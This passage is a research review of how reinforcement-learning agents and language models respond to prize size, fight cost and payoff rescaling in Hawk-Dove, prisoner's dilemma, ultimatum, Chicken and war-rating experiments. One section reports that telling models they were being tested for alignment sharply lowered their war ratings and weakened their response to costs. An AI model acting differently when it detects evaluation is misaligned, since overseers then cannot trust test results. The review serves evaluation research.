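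A frozen Gathering agent has slightly more information, because it can see apples and so could fire less on a map where they are plentiful. It can't see how long a removal lasts, and it couldn't see a penalty per shot either. Leibo and colleagues ran trained policies in settings other than the ones they had learned in, to work out which type of game each setting produced. They reported the policies' rewards in those matches but not how often the agents fired. Measuring that would have partly tested whether the agents adjust their aggression to the setting.

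An agent that keeps learning after the cost changes can adjust, but possibly very slowly. The factor p(1 − p) in the policy-gradient formula is 0.25 for an agent that attacks half the time and about 0.01 for one that attacks 99 percent of the time. Facing the same opponents and the same new cost, the second agent changes its preference about 25 times more slowly. An experimenter who retrained it only briefly could easily mistake it for an agent that ignores costs.

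Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number shouldn't change how agents play, but it can also affect what they learn. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied agents that learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by rewarding or penalising each other. In one existing method, cooperating agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the paper's example, a token must be worth at least 1 point for cooperation to be worthwhile. If every payoff is ten times larger, the token must be worth 10, so a token still worth 1 no longer works. A second method, which learns how large its payments should be, also produced cooperation at the original payoffs but did worse when the researchers scaled them. Altmann and colleagues propose payments that grow with the payoffs because they are based on the difference between the agents' rewards.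 This evidence is about cooperation rather than fighting, and the agents keep learning throughout. It suggests that anyone who raises the stakes for a trained agent should check whether its learning method depends on the size of the rewards.

A proper test of whether agents adjust would vary a visible penalty for attacking during training, then measure how often they attack at penalty levels they had never encountered. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do this, although a small one could have gone unnoticed. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) measures aggressiveness in two apple-gathering games while varying which other agents each agent cares about, but it leaves apple regrowth at its default.

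Some related work does train across many payoffs. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on equilibrium answers to games with random payoffs, action labels and action order. But the model learns by copying these answers, not from rewards that include the cost of fighting. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) uses a learning algorithm to find equilibrium effort in Tullock contests, including contests between unequal players. Because the algorithm is meant to solve the game, its success shows that learning can find the right amount of effort, but not whether an agent trained in one contest would change its effort in another.

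## Do language models react to bigger numbers when the incentives are the same?

Multiplying every reward by the same number can change what an agent learns in training. A language model that reads a game in its prompt does no such learning, so if its choices change when every payoff is ten times larger, it must be reacting to the numbers or to something it associates with them. Four studies from 2026 give evidence on whether this happens. They record how often models cooperate, which action they pick in matching pennies and how they divide a sum of money. None of them measures attacks, so they can only show whether larger numbers alone change a model's choices.

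### A prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales

Han and colleagues ran the most thorough test, in a paper accepted by the journal Interface Focus. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which the prompt described as a criminal interrogation. At the original scale, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. They tested five models in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. There were 10,000 games, 200 for each model at each scale.

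The prompts came from FAIRGAME, a testing framework that Buscemi and colleagues published in 2025. Tests with FAIRGAME had already shown that payoffs and language affect how models play repeated games. But Han and colleagues know of no earlier study that treated rescaling the payoffs as a change that should have no effect and tested it across many models and languages.

Cooperation rates differed across scales in all five models, though they should have been the same. The table shows the rates in percent at six of the ten scales. The last two columns show the highest rate minus the lowest, in percentage points, first over all ten scales and then over the six scales of 1 and above.

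| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range, all scales | Range, 1 upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
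| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 | 25.6 |

A range like this would be above zero even if the scale had no effect, because cooperation rates vary by chance. The researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how large a range chance would produce. No shuffle produced a range as large as the real one for four of the models, and about one in 500 did for Haiku.

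GPT and Grok cooperated more as the numbers grew, and Qwen slightly less. Haiku and Gemini moved up and down without a clear trend.

The two largest changes were in GPT and Grok, which both cooperated more when payoffs were larger. Players who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake will also react to rescaling, but that can't explain these changes. Defecting always pays more within a single round, so fewer mistakes should mean less cooperation. Han and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they simulated a population in which players copy better-paid strategies. Larger payoffs made constant defection more common in the simulation but less common among the models taken together.

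### Payoffs below 1

Most of the movement happened at small payoffs. Grok's cooperation rate rose from 27 percent at a factor of 0.01 to 81 percent at a factor of 1, and was only 6 points higher at 1,000. All five ranges shrink when the scales below 1 are left out. (Some of that is automatic, since six scales give fewer chances of an extreme value than ten.)

Part of the reason may be how models process numbers. They split text into short chunks called tokens, and penalties such as 0.02 and 0.06 are rarer in text than 2 and 6 and break into different tokens. Decimals can't be the whole explanation, because Grok cooperated only 63 percent of the time at a factor of 0.5, where the penalties are the whole numbers 1, 3 and 5, compared with 82 percent at 0.25, where they are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Its cooperation rate dipped again at a factor of 100, where every penalty is a round number.

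Han and colleagues offer three other explanations. The interrogation story and the line about the model's character may influence the models more when the penalties are small. Developers also train their models differently after the initial training on text. And models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no version that ranked the outcomes only in words, which would have shown whether numbers matter at all.

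At the two smallest factors, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more often when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, by 22 points for Haiku and 46 for Gemini. At the larger factors, Haiku and Gemini cooperated more when the prompt called them cooperative, by 21 and 22 points, and GPT's gap almost disappeared. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every factor, and Qwen's gap was still 68 points at the larger ones. The researchers think these two models may have read the story differently, since a suspect can cooperate with an accomplice or with the interrogators, but they did not test this.

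### Opposite movements inside an average

Haiku's average cooperation rate has the smallest range in the table because its reactions to payoff scale under the cooperative and selfish instructions nearly cancel out. Half of the players in each cell had each instruction, so we can work out both rates from the published figures. When the prompt called Haiku cooperative, its cooperation rate rose from about 28 percent at the two smallest factors to about 52 percent at the others. When the prompt called it selfish, the rate fell from about 50 to 32 percent.

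Averaging over models has the same effect. The five models' cooperation rates have an average range of 24.9 points, but their combined rate has a range of only 15.4 points, because some models' rates rose where others' fell. Six of the ten pairs of models have negatively correlated curves.

Sensitivity to scale also varied with language, by a factor of about two within each model. English produced the largest range for four of the five models, and Grok's range in English was 85.5 points. These differences may come from a mistake in the prompts rather than from the languages themselves. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this mistake from the original FAIRGAME files so that their prompts would match the published ones. The wording was the same at every scale, so comparisons within a language are still fair, but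 the contradiction might affect a model's choices differently when the numbers are larger.

### Foster's much smaller effect

Raising all the prizes in proportion had very little effect on the models' choices in Foster's matching-pennies experiment. He ran every game with a base prize of $10, $100 and $1,000, and scaled the other prizes to match. A tenfold rise moved no model's average share of Top or Left choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. He notes that payoff size also has little systematic effect on how people play similar games.

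The results are more similar than they appear, because Foster's smallest prize was $10 and he never used fractions. Between factors of 1 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, each tenfold rise changed cooperation only slightly on average: up 2.6 points for GPT and 1.9 for Grok, and down 3.1 for Gemini and less than 2 for the other two. All of these changes are smaller than Foster's 4.4 points.

The average change also hides large jumps in both experiments. In one of Foster's games, GPT-6 Luna chose Left in 17.5 percent of replies at $10, 32.5 percent at $100 and 19.2 percent at $1,000. Grok's cooperation rate was 88 percent at a factor of 10, 65 percent at 100 and 87 percent at 1,000. Foster concludes that the particular amount affects choices the way presentation does, not as an incentive. That also seems to describe Grok above a factor of 1.

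His averages also had less room to change. The balanced order of his prompts kept the share near one half in the symmetric game, and most of the models that reasoned first already chose Top almost every time as Row in the unequal games. An average over all these games would stay fairly steady even if prize size affected the choices that could still vary. The 4.4-point limit is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that large numbers don't affect the models' choices.

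Reasoning probably didn't keep Foster's averages steady, since the limit also holds for the three open-weight models when they answered immediately. The prisoner's dilemma used a non-reasoning version of Grok. The remaining differences are harder to judge. Foster's game lasted one round, offered prizes instead of penalties, and had no crime story or line about the model's character. No model took part in both experiments. Running the prisoner's dilemma again with prizes and without the line about character would show whether either matters.

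### Bargaining games, where stakes can matter

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In theory, players who care only about money should offer and accept the smallest possible amount, however large the sum. People usually offer much more, partly because responders often reject offers that seem unfair.

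A reaction to stakes can be sensible here. Suppose a responder is willing to give up $2 to punish an unfair proposer. It would reject anything below 20 percent of $10, but only offers below 2 percent of $100. A proposer who expects this should offer a smaller share when the stakes are higher. But a cautious proposer who doesn't know what the responder will accept may offer a larger share to protect the larger sum. We can't call either response an error unless we know what the players care about besides money.

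*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) repeated an experiment that Andersen and colleagues had run with villagers in northeast India. The villagers divided stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The new study gave ten language models the proposers' instructions and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. The table shows the average percentage offered. Most of the figures for models come from about 300 replies.

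| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
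| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

(The paper's appendix lists the software identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models that its text calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.)

The villagers offered a smaller share at each higher stake, although only 24 of them made an offer at 20,000 rupees. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the only model whose share also fell at every step, but this may not show that it took the stakes into account. One rupee is 5 percent of 20 rupees but 0.5 percent of 200, so a model that ignored the stakes and always offered one rupee would still show a steep decline. Kimi offered exactly those two shares at 20 and 200 rupees. Gemini's pattern was similar, with average offers of about 1 rupee out of 20, 3 out of 200 and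 6 out of 2,000.

Polachek and colleagues also tested the dictator game, in which the other player can't reject the division. GPT-5.1 gave away 46 percent of 20 rupees, 13 percent of 2,000 and 47 percent of 200,000. Sonnet 4.5 gave half at three of the stakes but only a fifth at 2,000. The risk of rejection can't explain these swings, which were larger in both models than those in the ultimatum game. A preference about giving could depend on the amount, but it is hard to think of a reasonable one that would make a model so much less generous with 2,000 rupees than with 20 or 200,000.

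The prompts may have added to the instability. They told the models to answer as if they were human, then explained that the smallest possible offer would earn the most if the responder cared only about money. In one printed example, DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth between these two hints many times before offering 5 rupees out of 20. Telling the models that they each already owned 493 rupees, separate from the money being divided, lowered the offers of nine of the ten, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi. The villagers' wealth had no significant effect on their offers.

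In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to play both roles in the ultimatum game, with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. As responders, the models stated the smallest share they would accept. The table gives average shares in percent and the change in percentage points for each tenfold rise in the stakes.

| Model | Share offered | Change per tenfold rise | Smallest share accepted | Change per tenfold rise |
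|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | −5.1 | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 | 11.8 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 | 36.3 | −4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 | 10.0 | +2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | 46.7 | +0.4 |

Four of the six models offered significantly less as the stakes rose. Each model also played the responder, so its offers can be compared with what it was willing to accept. DeepSeek and the smaller Llama were consistent, as they made lower offers at higher stakes and also accepted lower ones. Gemma accepted lower offers but made higher ones, while the larger Llama demanded more and offered less. The behaviour of these two would make sense only if they expected their opponents to react to stakes differently from themselves. GPT-5 mini hardly reacted in either role and came closest to the theoretical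 prediction for players who care only about money.

The direction of the effect could also depend on who was playing. When Gemma played for itself against another AI, its offer fell by 15 points with each tenfold rise in the stakes. When it advised a person playing against an AI, the share it recommended rose by 29 points. Araujo and Uhlig can predict most of the models' offers from the stakes and the identity of the players, so the offers aren't random, though they may still not be a sensible response to the stakes.

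### What this means for measuring aggression

An agent that attacks more when every number grows has not shown that it weighs the prize against the fight cost. Nor has one that attacks more when only the prize grows, because that change also puts a larger number in the prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent plays Hawk-Dove and we double its prize, then double its fight cost as well:

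| Prize | Fight cost | Prize divided by fight cost | Aggression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 8 | 20 | 0.4 | 60% |

The agent seems to react to the size of the prize and ignore the fight cost. Its attack rate rises from 40 to 60 percent with the larger prize, and it still attacks 60 percent of the time in the last row, where the incentives are the same as in the first. Lowering the fight cost from 10 to 5 would be another good test, because it makes the numbers smaller but gives the agent more reason to attack.

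A single rescaled game may not be enough. Comparing Grok only at factors of 10 and 1,000 would have shown a difference of about one point and missed the 22-point drop at 100. It makes sense to use several factors, keep all payoffs at or above 1, and report each model and each instruction about the model's character separately. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since at list prices Han and colleagues paid between about $4 and $67 for each model's 2,000 games.

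Grok's cooperation rate varied by 26 points across the scales from 1 upwards, even though the incentives stayed the same. If its aggression rate varied as much in a rescaled Hawk-Dove game, a 20-point rise after an increase in the prize would be weak evidence that it had responded to the change in incentives.

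## Do language models attack less when attacking pays less?

Language models are less willing to start an imaginary war when the prompt describes it as costly or unlikely to succeed. This seems to be the most direct evidence so far, but it comes from ratings that models gave with no opponent. In experiments where models can attack each other, researchers have varied the number of players, what the players know and whether they can talk, but have mostly kept the prize and the fight cost the same. Many models also attack so rarely or so often that the effect of changing either would be hard to see.

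### Contests that nobody seems to have run

Contests would be a good way to test whether language models respond to prize and cost, because theory predicts exactly how players should act for each combination and dozens of laboratory studies show what people do. Teo reviewed fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare language models with people in strategic games, and found none that used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. He searched alone and the search was preliminary, so he may have missed some studies, and others may have appeared since.

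Researchers have had language models bid in all-pay auctions, but for purposes other than testing incentives. Zhang and Sarkar used one to test how models reason about opponents, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes one among its 38 games. Testing whether models respond to incentives would also require changing the prize or the cost of bidding while keeping everything else the same.

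Changing the cost would be more informative than changing the prize if Teo is right that models retrieve textbook solutions. In a Tullock contest with a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit, a model that chose the equilibrium effort of 25 units might have retrieved the rule that effort is a quarter of the prize. Raising the cost to 2 per unit lowers the equilibrium effort to 12.5 units, but the rule still gives 25. If the prize doubles instead, the rule and the calculation both give 50, so the experimenter can't tell which one the model used.

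### Rating a war as its costs change

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model played the leader of a country who could launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompt gave five forecasts, each either "low" or "high": the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, so the effect of each forecast can be separated from those of the other four.

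The average rating was 20.7. Chupilkin also repeated the whole experiment after adding a sentence at the start of the prompt to tell the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The table shows how much the rating changed when each forecast went from low to high, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a model's own ratings were spread.

| Forecast raised from low to high | Original prompt | With the sentence about testing |
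|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

With the original prompt, all five effects go in the direction you would expect from a sensible decision-maker. The word "high" raised the models' willingness to attack when it described the odds and lowered it when it described a cost, so they weren't simply reacting to the word. The reactions to bigger numbers that Han and colleagues found can't explain the result, because the prompt contains no amounts. No opponent makes a choice, so a model doesn't have to guess how likely the other side is to fight back.

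Military victims and economic cost, the costs most like a fight cost, each moved the rating only a quarter to a third as much as the odds of success did. Civilian victims moved it more than twice as much as either. The prompt doesn't say whose civilians they are, but if a model treats them as civilians of the country under attack, it is responding to harm done to the victim. Many people would want a model to respond to that harm, but doing so is different from attacking less because attacking pays less.

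The aim of the war was the same in every prompt, so the prize never changed. Varying the odds of success is a partial substitute for varying the prize. For a decision-maker who cares only about the average result, the expected gain from a war is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, so better odds work much like a larger prize. The models' strong response to the odds suggests, but doesn't show, that they would also respond to changes in the prize.

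Because the prompt uses labels, a model can count a high cost against a war without calculating anything, and Chupilkin notes that labels can't show how the response grows with the size of the cost. The prompt also lists the odds of success first and the economic cost last. The effects get smaller roughly in the order the factors are listed, so position may explain part of the ranking.

A model's rating could also fall without changing whether it attacks. If it would order the war only at ratings above 50, for example, it would not attack at either 35 or 10.

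### The same kind of question with numbers

An earlier experiment gave figures for most of the costs. Researchers had already simulated crises in which several models played governments over many turns, and the models often escalated. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) argues that such simulations are too complex to show which factor drives a decision, so he gave GPT-4o mini a single decision in each of five invented crises, including a preemptive war and an intervention to protect civilians. He varied seven features independently, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how definitely it would order an invasion within a month. He collected 64,000 replies, 100 for each combination of features in each crisis.

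| Feature | Low value | High value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Deaths among own soldiers | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |

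The seventh feature, whether the opportunity to invade would soon close, changed the score by only about 1 point. The size of the numbers can't explain these results, because higher percentages for victory raised the score and higher death tolls lowered it. Position in the prompt can't explain the ranking either, since condemnation came sixth in the list and had the largest effect of the four costs.

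Chupilkin finds it worrying that civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four. But his high value for civilian deaths is only about twice the low one, while his high value for military deaths is about ten times the low one. The score fell by roughly 1.1 points per thousand extra civilian deaths and 0.8 per thousand extra military deaths, which reverses the ranking of the two. This comparison is rough because the values were worded as "or more" and "or fewer", so the exact differences are unknown. An experimenter has to raise two costs by comparable amounts to tell which one affects an agent more.

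The costs also mattered more when domestic support was high. A rise in military deaths lowered the score by 10.4 points when support was high and by 4.8 when it was low. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that leaders worry less about casualties when the public backs them. He also offers a simpler explanation, that low support already pushes the score towards zero and leaves it less room to fall. The averages support this explanation, since they imply that the score fell by roughly 20 percent both times, from about 53 to 42 with high support and from about 24 to 20 with low support.

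Chupilkin repeated one of the crises, a war over a sphere of influence, with four other models. The table gives each model's average score and how much the score changed when each feature went from low to high.

| Model | Average score | Chance of victory | Own soldiers' deaths | Economic loss | Civilian deaths | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7 | +24.9 | −5.0 | −5.2 | −3.9 | −8.5 |
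| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 | −16.7 | −7.1 | −2.3 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 | −5.6 | −1.1 | −5.1 | −6.6 |

All twenty cost effects are negative, as they should be, although four are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Sonnet made the clearest mistake by becoming less willing to invade when victory was more likely. Chupilkin suggests that it may have struggled with the scenario. Yet Sonnet also responded more strongly than any other model to deaths among its own soldiers, so a single score for sensitivity to incentives would have hidden that it handled one feature well and another badly.

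These models are old, and the results for the 20 newer ones are better evidence about current systems. But both experiments support the main findings that costs lower the willingness to attack and that the odds of winning usually matter more than any single cost to the attacker.

### Ratings close to zero

GPT-4o's score averaged only 2.1, and it fell from about 2.5 to 1.7 when the death toll among its own soldiers was high. That drop is less than a point, but it is a third of the score. GPT-4o mini's score fell by more points, but only by about 14 percent. Neither measure is clearly the right one. If the score stands for a probability of invading, the drop in points shows how many wars the higher death toll prevents, and GPT-4o would start very few in any case. The percentage is better for judging whether the model takes the deaths into account.

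In the newer experiment, the sentence about testing also pushed the models' ratings towards zero. Their average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to 0.06 because it answered zero almost every time, whatever the forecasts were. Those answers alone would suggest that the model ignored costs, but it had used most of the same information when the sentence was absent.

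Lack of room is not the whole explanation for the weaker effects. The figures in standard deviations already allow for the narrower spread of the ratings, and most still shrank. Economic cost kept only about a quarter of its earlier effect, and the odds of success about two-thirds. The effect of civilian victims stayed roughly the same, so it became the largest factor for 12 of the models, when the odds of success had been the largest for 17. (Standardising can't recover a response from a model like Gemini that gives the same answer every time.)

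Chupilkin concludes only that the models' answers depended on the prompt's description of the test, not that the models were deceiving anyone. Researchers studying aggression therefore shouldn't reveal in the prompt what they are measuring, because doing so could make a model look both more peaceful and less responsive to its own costs.

### Chicken with a more expensive collision

One large experiment raised only the fight cost. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models played both the ordinary and a "high stakes" version of Chicken against scripted opponents, and 16 of them also played each other. The models could see all previous rounds. Neutral letters stood for the two actions, and their order changed at random. This is close to a proper test of fight cost, but the paper reports one risk-taking index for each model instead of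 comparing the two versions.

For 20 of the 25 models, that index was below 0.09, meaning they refused to give way in fewer than 9 percent of rounds. If two such models met, both would give way in at least 82 percent of rounds. Under the standard Hawk-Dove payoffs, that would be a poor response to the incentives. Against an opponent who refuses only 9 percent of the time, refusing has the higher average payoff unless the fight cost is more than 11 times the prize. The paper suggests that training discourages extreme outputs, which would make the models' caution a general habit.

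Models this cautious can't respond much to a larger collision cost, since even if they stopped attacking completely, the rate would fall by only a few percentage points. A smaller collision cost would be the better test. The data from every round are public, so someone could compare the two existing versions without running new games. The five models above 0.09 are the ones to look at first.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as games, also found that models often give way. Across 15 models playing Chicken, an average of 77 percent of the players' joint choices led to the outcome that is best for the worse-off player, which should mean that both gave way. In another 13 percent, only one player gave way. If the remaining 10 percent were collisions, the players refused to give way in about one decision in six.

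That average covers very different models. For the most cautious ones, both players gave way in 97 percent of joint choices. For the least cautious model, both gave way in 27 percent and only one did in another 31 percent, which leaves about 42 percent for collisions. That model would be a much better subject for an experiment on fight cost, because its aggression rate could rise or fall a lot.

### Attack or wait

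Models can also be near the opposite extreme. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of a model play a game in which each could attack or do nothing. The game ended after any round with an attack, or after ten peaceful rounds. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers. From best to worst, they were attacking while the other player did nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other player attacked. This is the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma, so the game corresponds to a conflict in which the fight cost is smaller than the prize.

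The basic version had two players, who didn't know how many rounds there would be. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third player, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting the players send public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, meaning that at least one player attacked. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

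| | Basic version | Three players | Known to last ten rounds | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |
| Share of players who attacked | 49 | 62 | 83 | 26 |

The bottom row is a better measure of aggression than the war rate, because a third player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If each player independently attacks half the time, two players go to war in 75 percent of games, which was GPT-5 Mini's rate in the basic version, and three go to war in 87.5 percent. By the same calculation for all four models, a third player would by itself raise the combined war rate from 65 to about 71 percent. The actual rate was 81 percent, so the players probably became more aggressive. Sonnet certainly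 did, since none of its players attacked in the basic version and at least one attacked in 30 percent of the three-player games.

All but one of the 52 wars in the basic version began in the first round, so the war rate mostly measures how a model responds to the opening prompt rather than to events during the game.

The models' private explanations suggest how they reasoned. GPT-5 wrote that attacking was safest because it ruled out the worst outcome. Sonnet favored patience because many peaceful rounds could be worth more than one successful attack. Chupilkin found that cooperation over an unknown number of rounds was the main idea in 51 percent of the explanations in the basic version, although nearly two-thirds of those games ended in war. This is possible because players gave an explanation every round, so peaceful games produced more of them. A game that ended in the first round produced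 two explanations, while a peaceful game produced twenty. The 28 peaceful games therefore accounted for about 84 percent of the explanations.

### Why a ranking of payoffs is not enough

Chupilkin ranked the outcomes instead of assigning them numbers so that the results wouldn't depend on one arbitrary set of payoffs. That makes some sense for studying how the structure of a game affects conflict, which was his aim. But it means that the experiment never changed the size of the prize or the fight cost, and the ranking alone doesn't determine which choice is right.

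Suppose, with invented figures, that each round of mutual peace is worth 3 points and is followed by another round half the time. Two players who never attack will then earn an average of 6 points each. Against a peaceful opponent, a player does better by keeping the peace if a surprise attack is worth 5 points, but by attacking at once if it is worth 10. Both cases rank the outcomes in the same order, so both fit the prompt. GPT-5 and Sonnet could therefore both have been responding sensibly to the payoffs they assumed, even though their war rates were 95% and 0%.

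Knowing which round is last doesn't settle whether to attack early either. Gemini reasoned that both players would attack in round ten, so there was no reason to wait in round nine, and so on back to the first round. This argument is standard for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the game continues whatever the players do. Here, an attack ends the game and any chance to earn more.

A player in round nine might expect the opponent to wait now and attack in the last round. If peace is worth 3 points, a surprise attack 5 and a mutual attack 1, attacking now earns 5 and waiting earns 3 + 1 = 4. If a mutual attack is worth 2.5 instead, waiting earns 5.5 and is the better choice, even though the ranking of the outcomes again stays the same. This assumes that points add up over the rounds, which the prompt doesn't specify. If only the final outcome counts, Gemini's argument holds.

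The 100 percent war rate is therefore good evidence that the models changed their behaviour when they learned how long the game would last, but weaker evidence that they worked out what the new situation required. War began in the first round in 60 of the 80 games, and in the last round in only one. With payoffs like those in the second case, two sensible players could have kept the peace for nine rounds.

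An experimenter could easily run a version of this game with numbers by announcing the chance of another round, keeping the value of peace at 3 and raising the value of a surprise attack from 5 to 10. Against a scripted opponent that never attacks, a player who wants the most points should switch from waiting to attacking. Raising only the damage from a mutual attack should make no difference against that opponent. A model that attacked less anyway would be holding back because of the word "damage", without checking whether the damage could happen.

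### Choosing a starting point with room to move

GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 basic games in Chupilkin's experiment, so its aggression could hardly have increased. Its rise to 100 percent with a third player is a difference of one game. If Chupilkin had doubled the prize instead, GPT-5 could have gone to war in all 20 games whether it responded strongly to the larger prize or not at all.

The effect of a larger prize is harder to detect in an agent that already attacks almost every time. Under the noisy-choice formula from quantal response equilibrium, an increase in incentive that raises an attack rate from 50 to 73 percent would raise a rate of 95 percent only to about 98. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the first change takes about 66 independent decisions in each condition and detecting the second takes about 540, so twenty games would be too few for either.

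A model near the ceiling has little room to attack more, but it can still attack less. Public messages lowered Gemini's war rate from 90 to 50 percent, but GPT-5's only from 95 to 90. GPT-5 had just as much room to fall, so its small drop is more informative than its small rise, which the ceiling limited. An experimenter testing a model that nearly always attacks should therefore raise the fight cost or shrink the prize. For the cautious models in Chicken, it makes more sense to enlarge the prize or lower the fight cost, while keeping the cost above the prize.

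A rate of zero in one setting also doesn't prove that a model will never attack. Sonnet's players never attacked in the 20 basic games or the 20 games with messages. But when they knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, at least one player attacked in every game.

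## What does a flat or erratic response say about behaviour when real stakes differ?

Suppose an agent plays Hawk-Dove for a prize of 4 points against a program that attacks half the time. The agent gives way in every game, at fight costs from 5 to 20. An agent maximising its expected points would have attacked whenever the cost was below 8. The flat response shows that this agent wasn't doing that, but it doesn't show why, and the reason matters for predicting what the agent would do in a real conflict.

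### Finding the cause of a flat curve

Each of the usual causes has a follow-up test that helps to separate it from the others.

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that would support this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the payoffs | Ask it, in a separate conversation, what it would receive in each outcome | Wrong answers, and a response once the prompt is clearer |
| Its aggression rate was already near 0 or 100 percent | Change the prize or fight cost a lot, in the direction that leaves room to move | The rate starts to change |
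| No cell crossed the switch point | Work out the best response in every cell, then add costs on the other side | The agent switches in the new cells |
| It holds a rule against attacking | Set the fight cost to zero and say that nobody receives the program's points | It still never attacks |
| It cares about the other player's payoff | Say that nobody receives the program's points, and change nothing else | It attacks where attacking pays |
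| It recalls the textbook answer | Present the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story | It responds only in the new version |
| It does not treat the stated payoffs as its own goal | Tell it that its only task is to earn as many points as possible | It responds only with this instruction |

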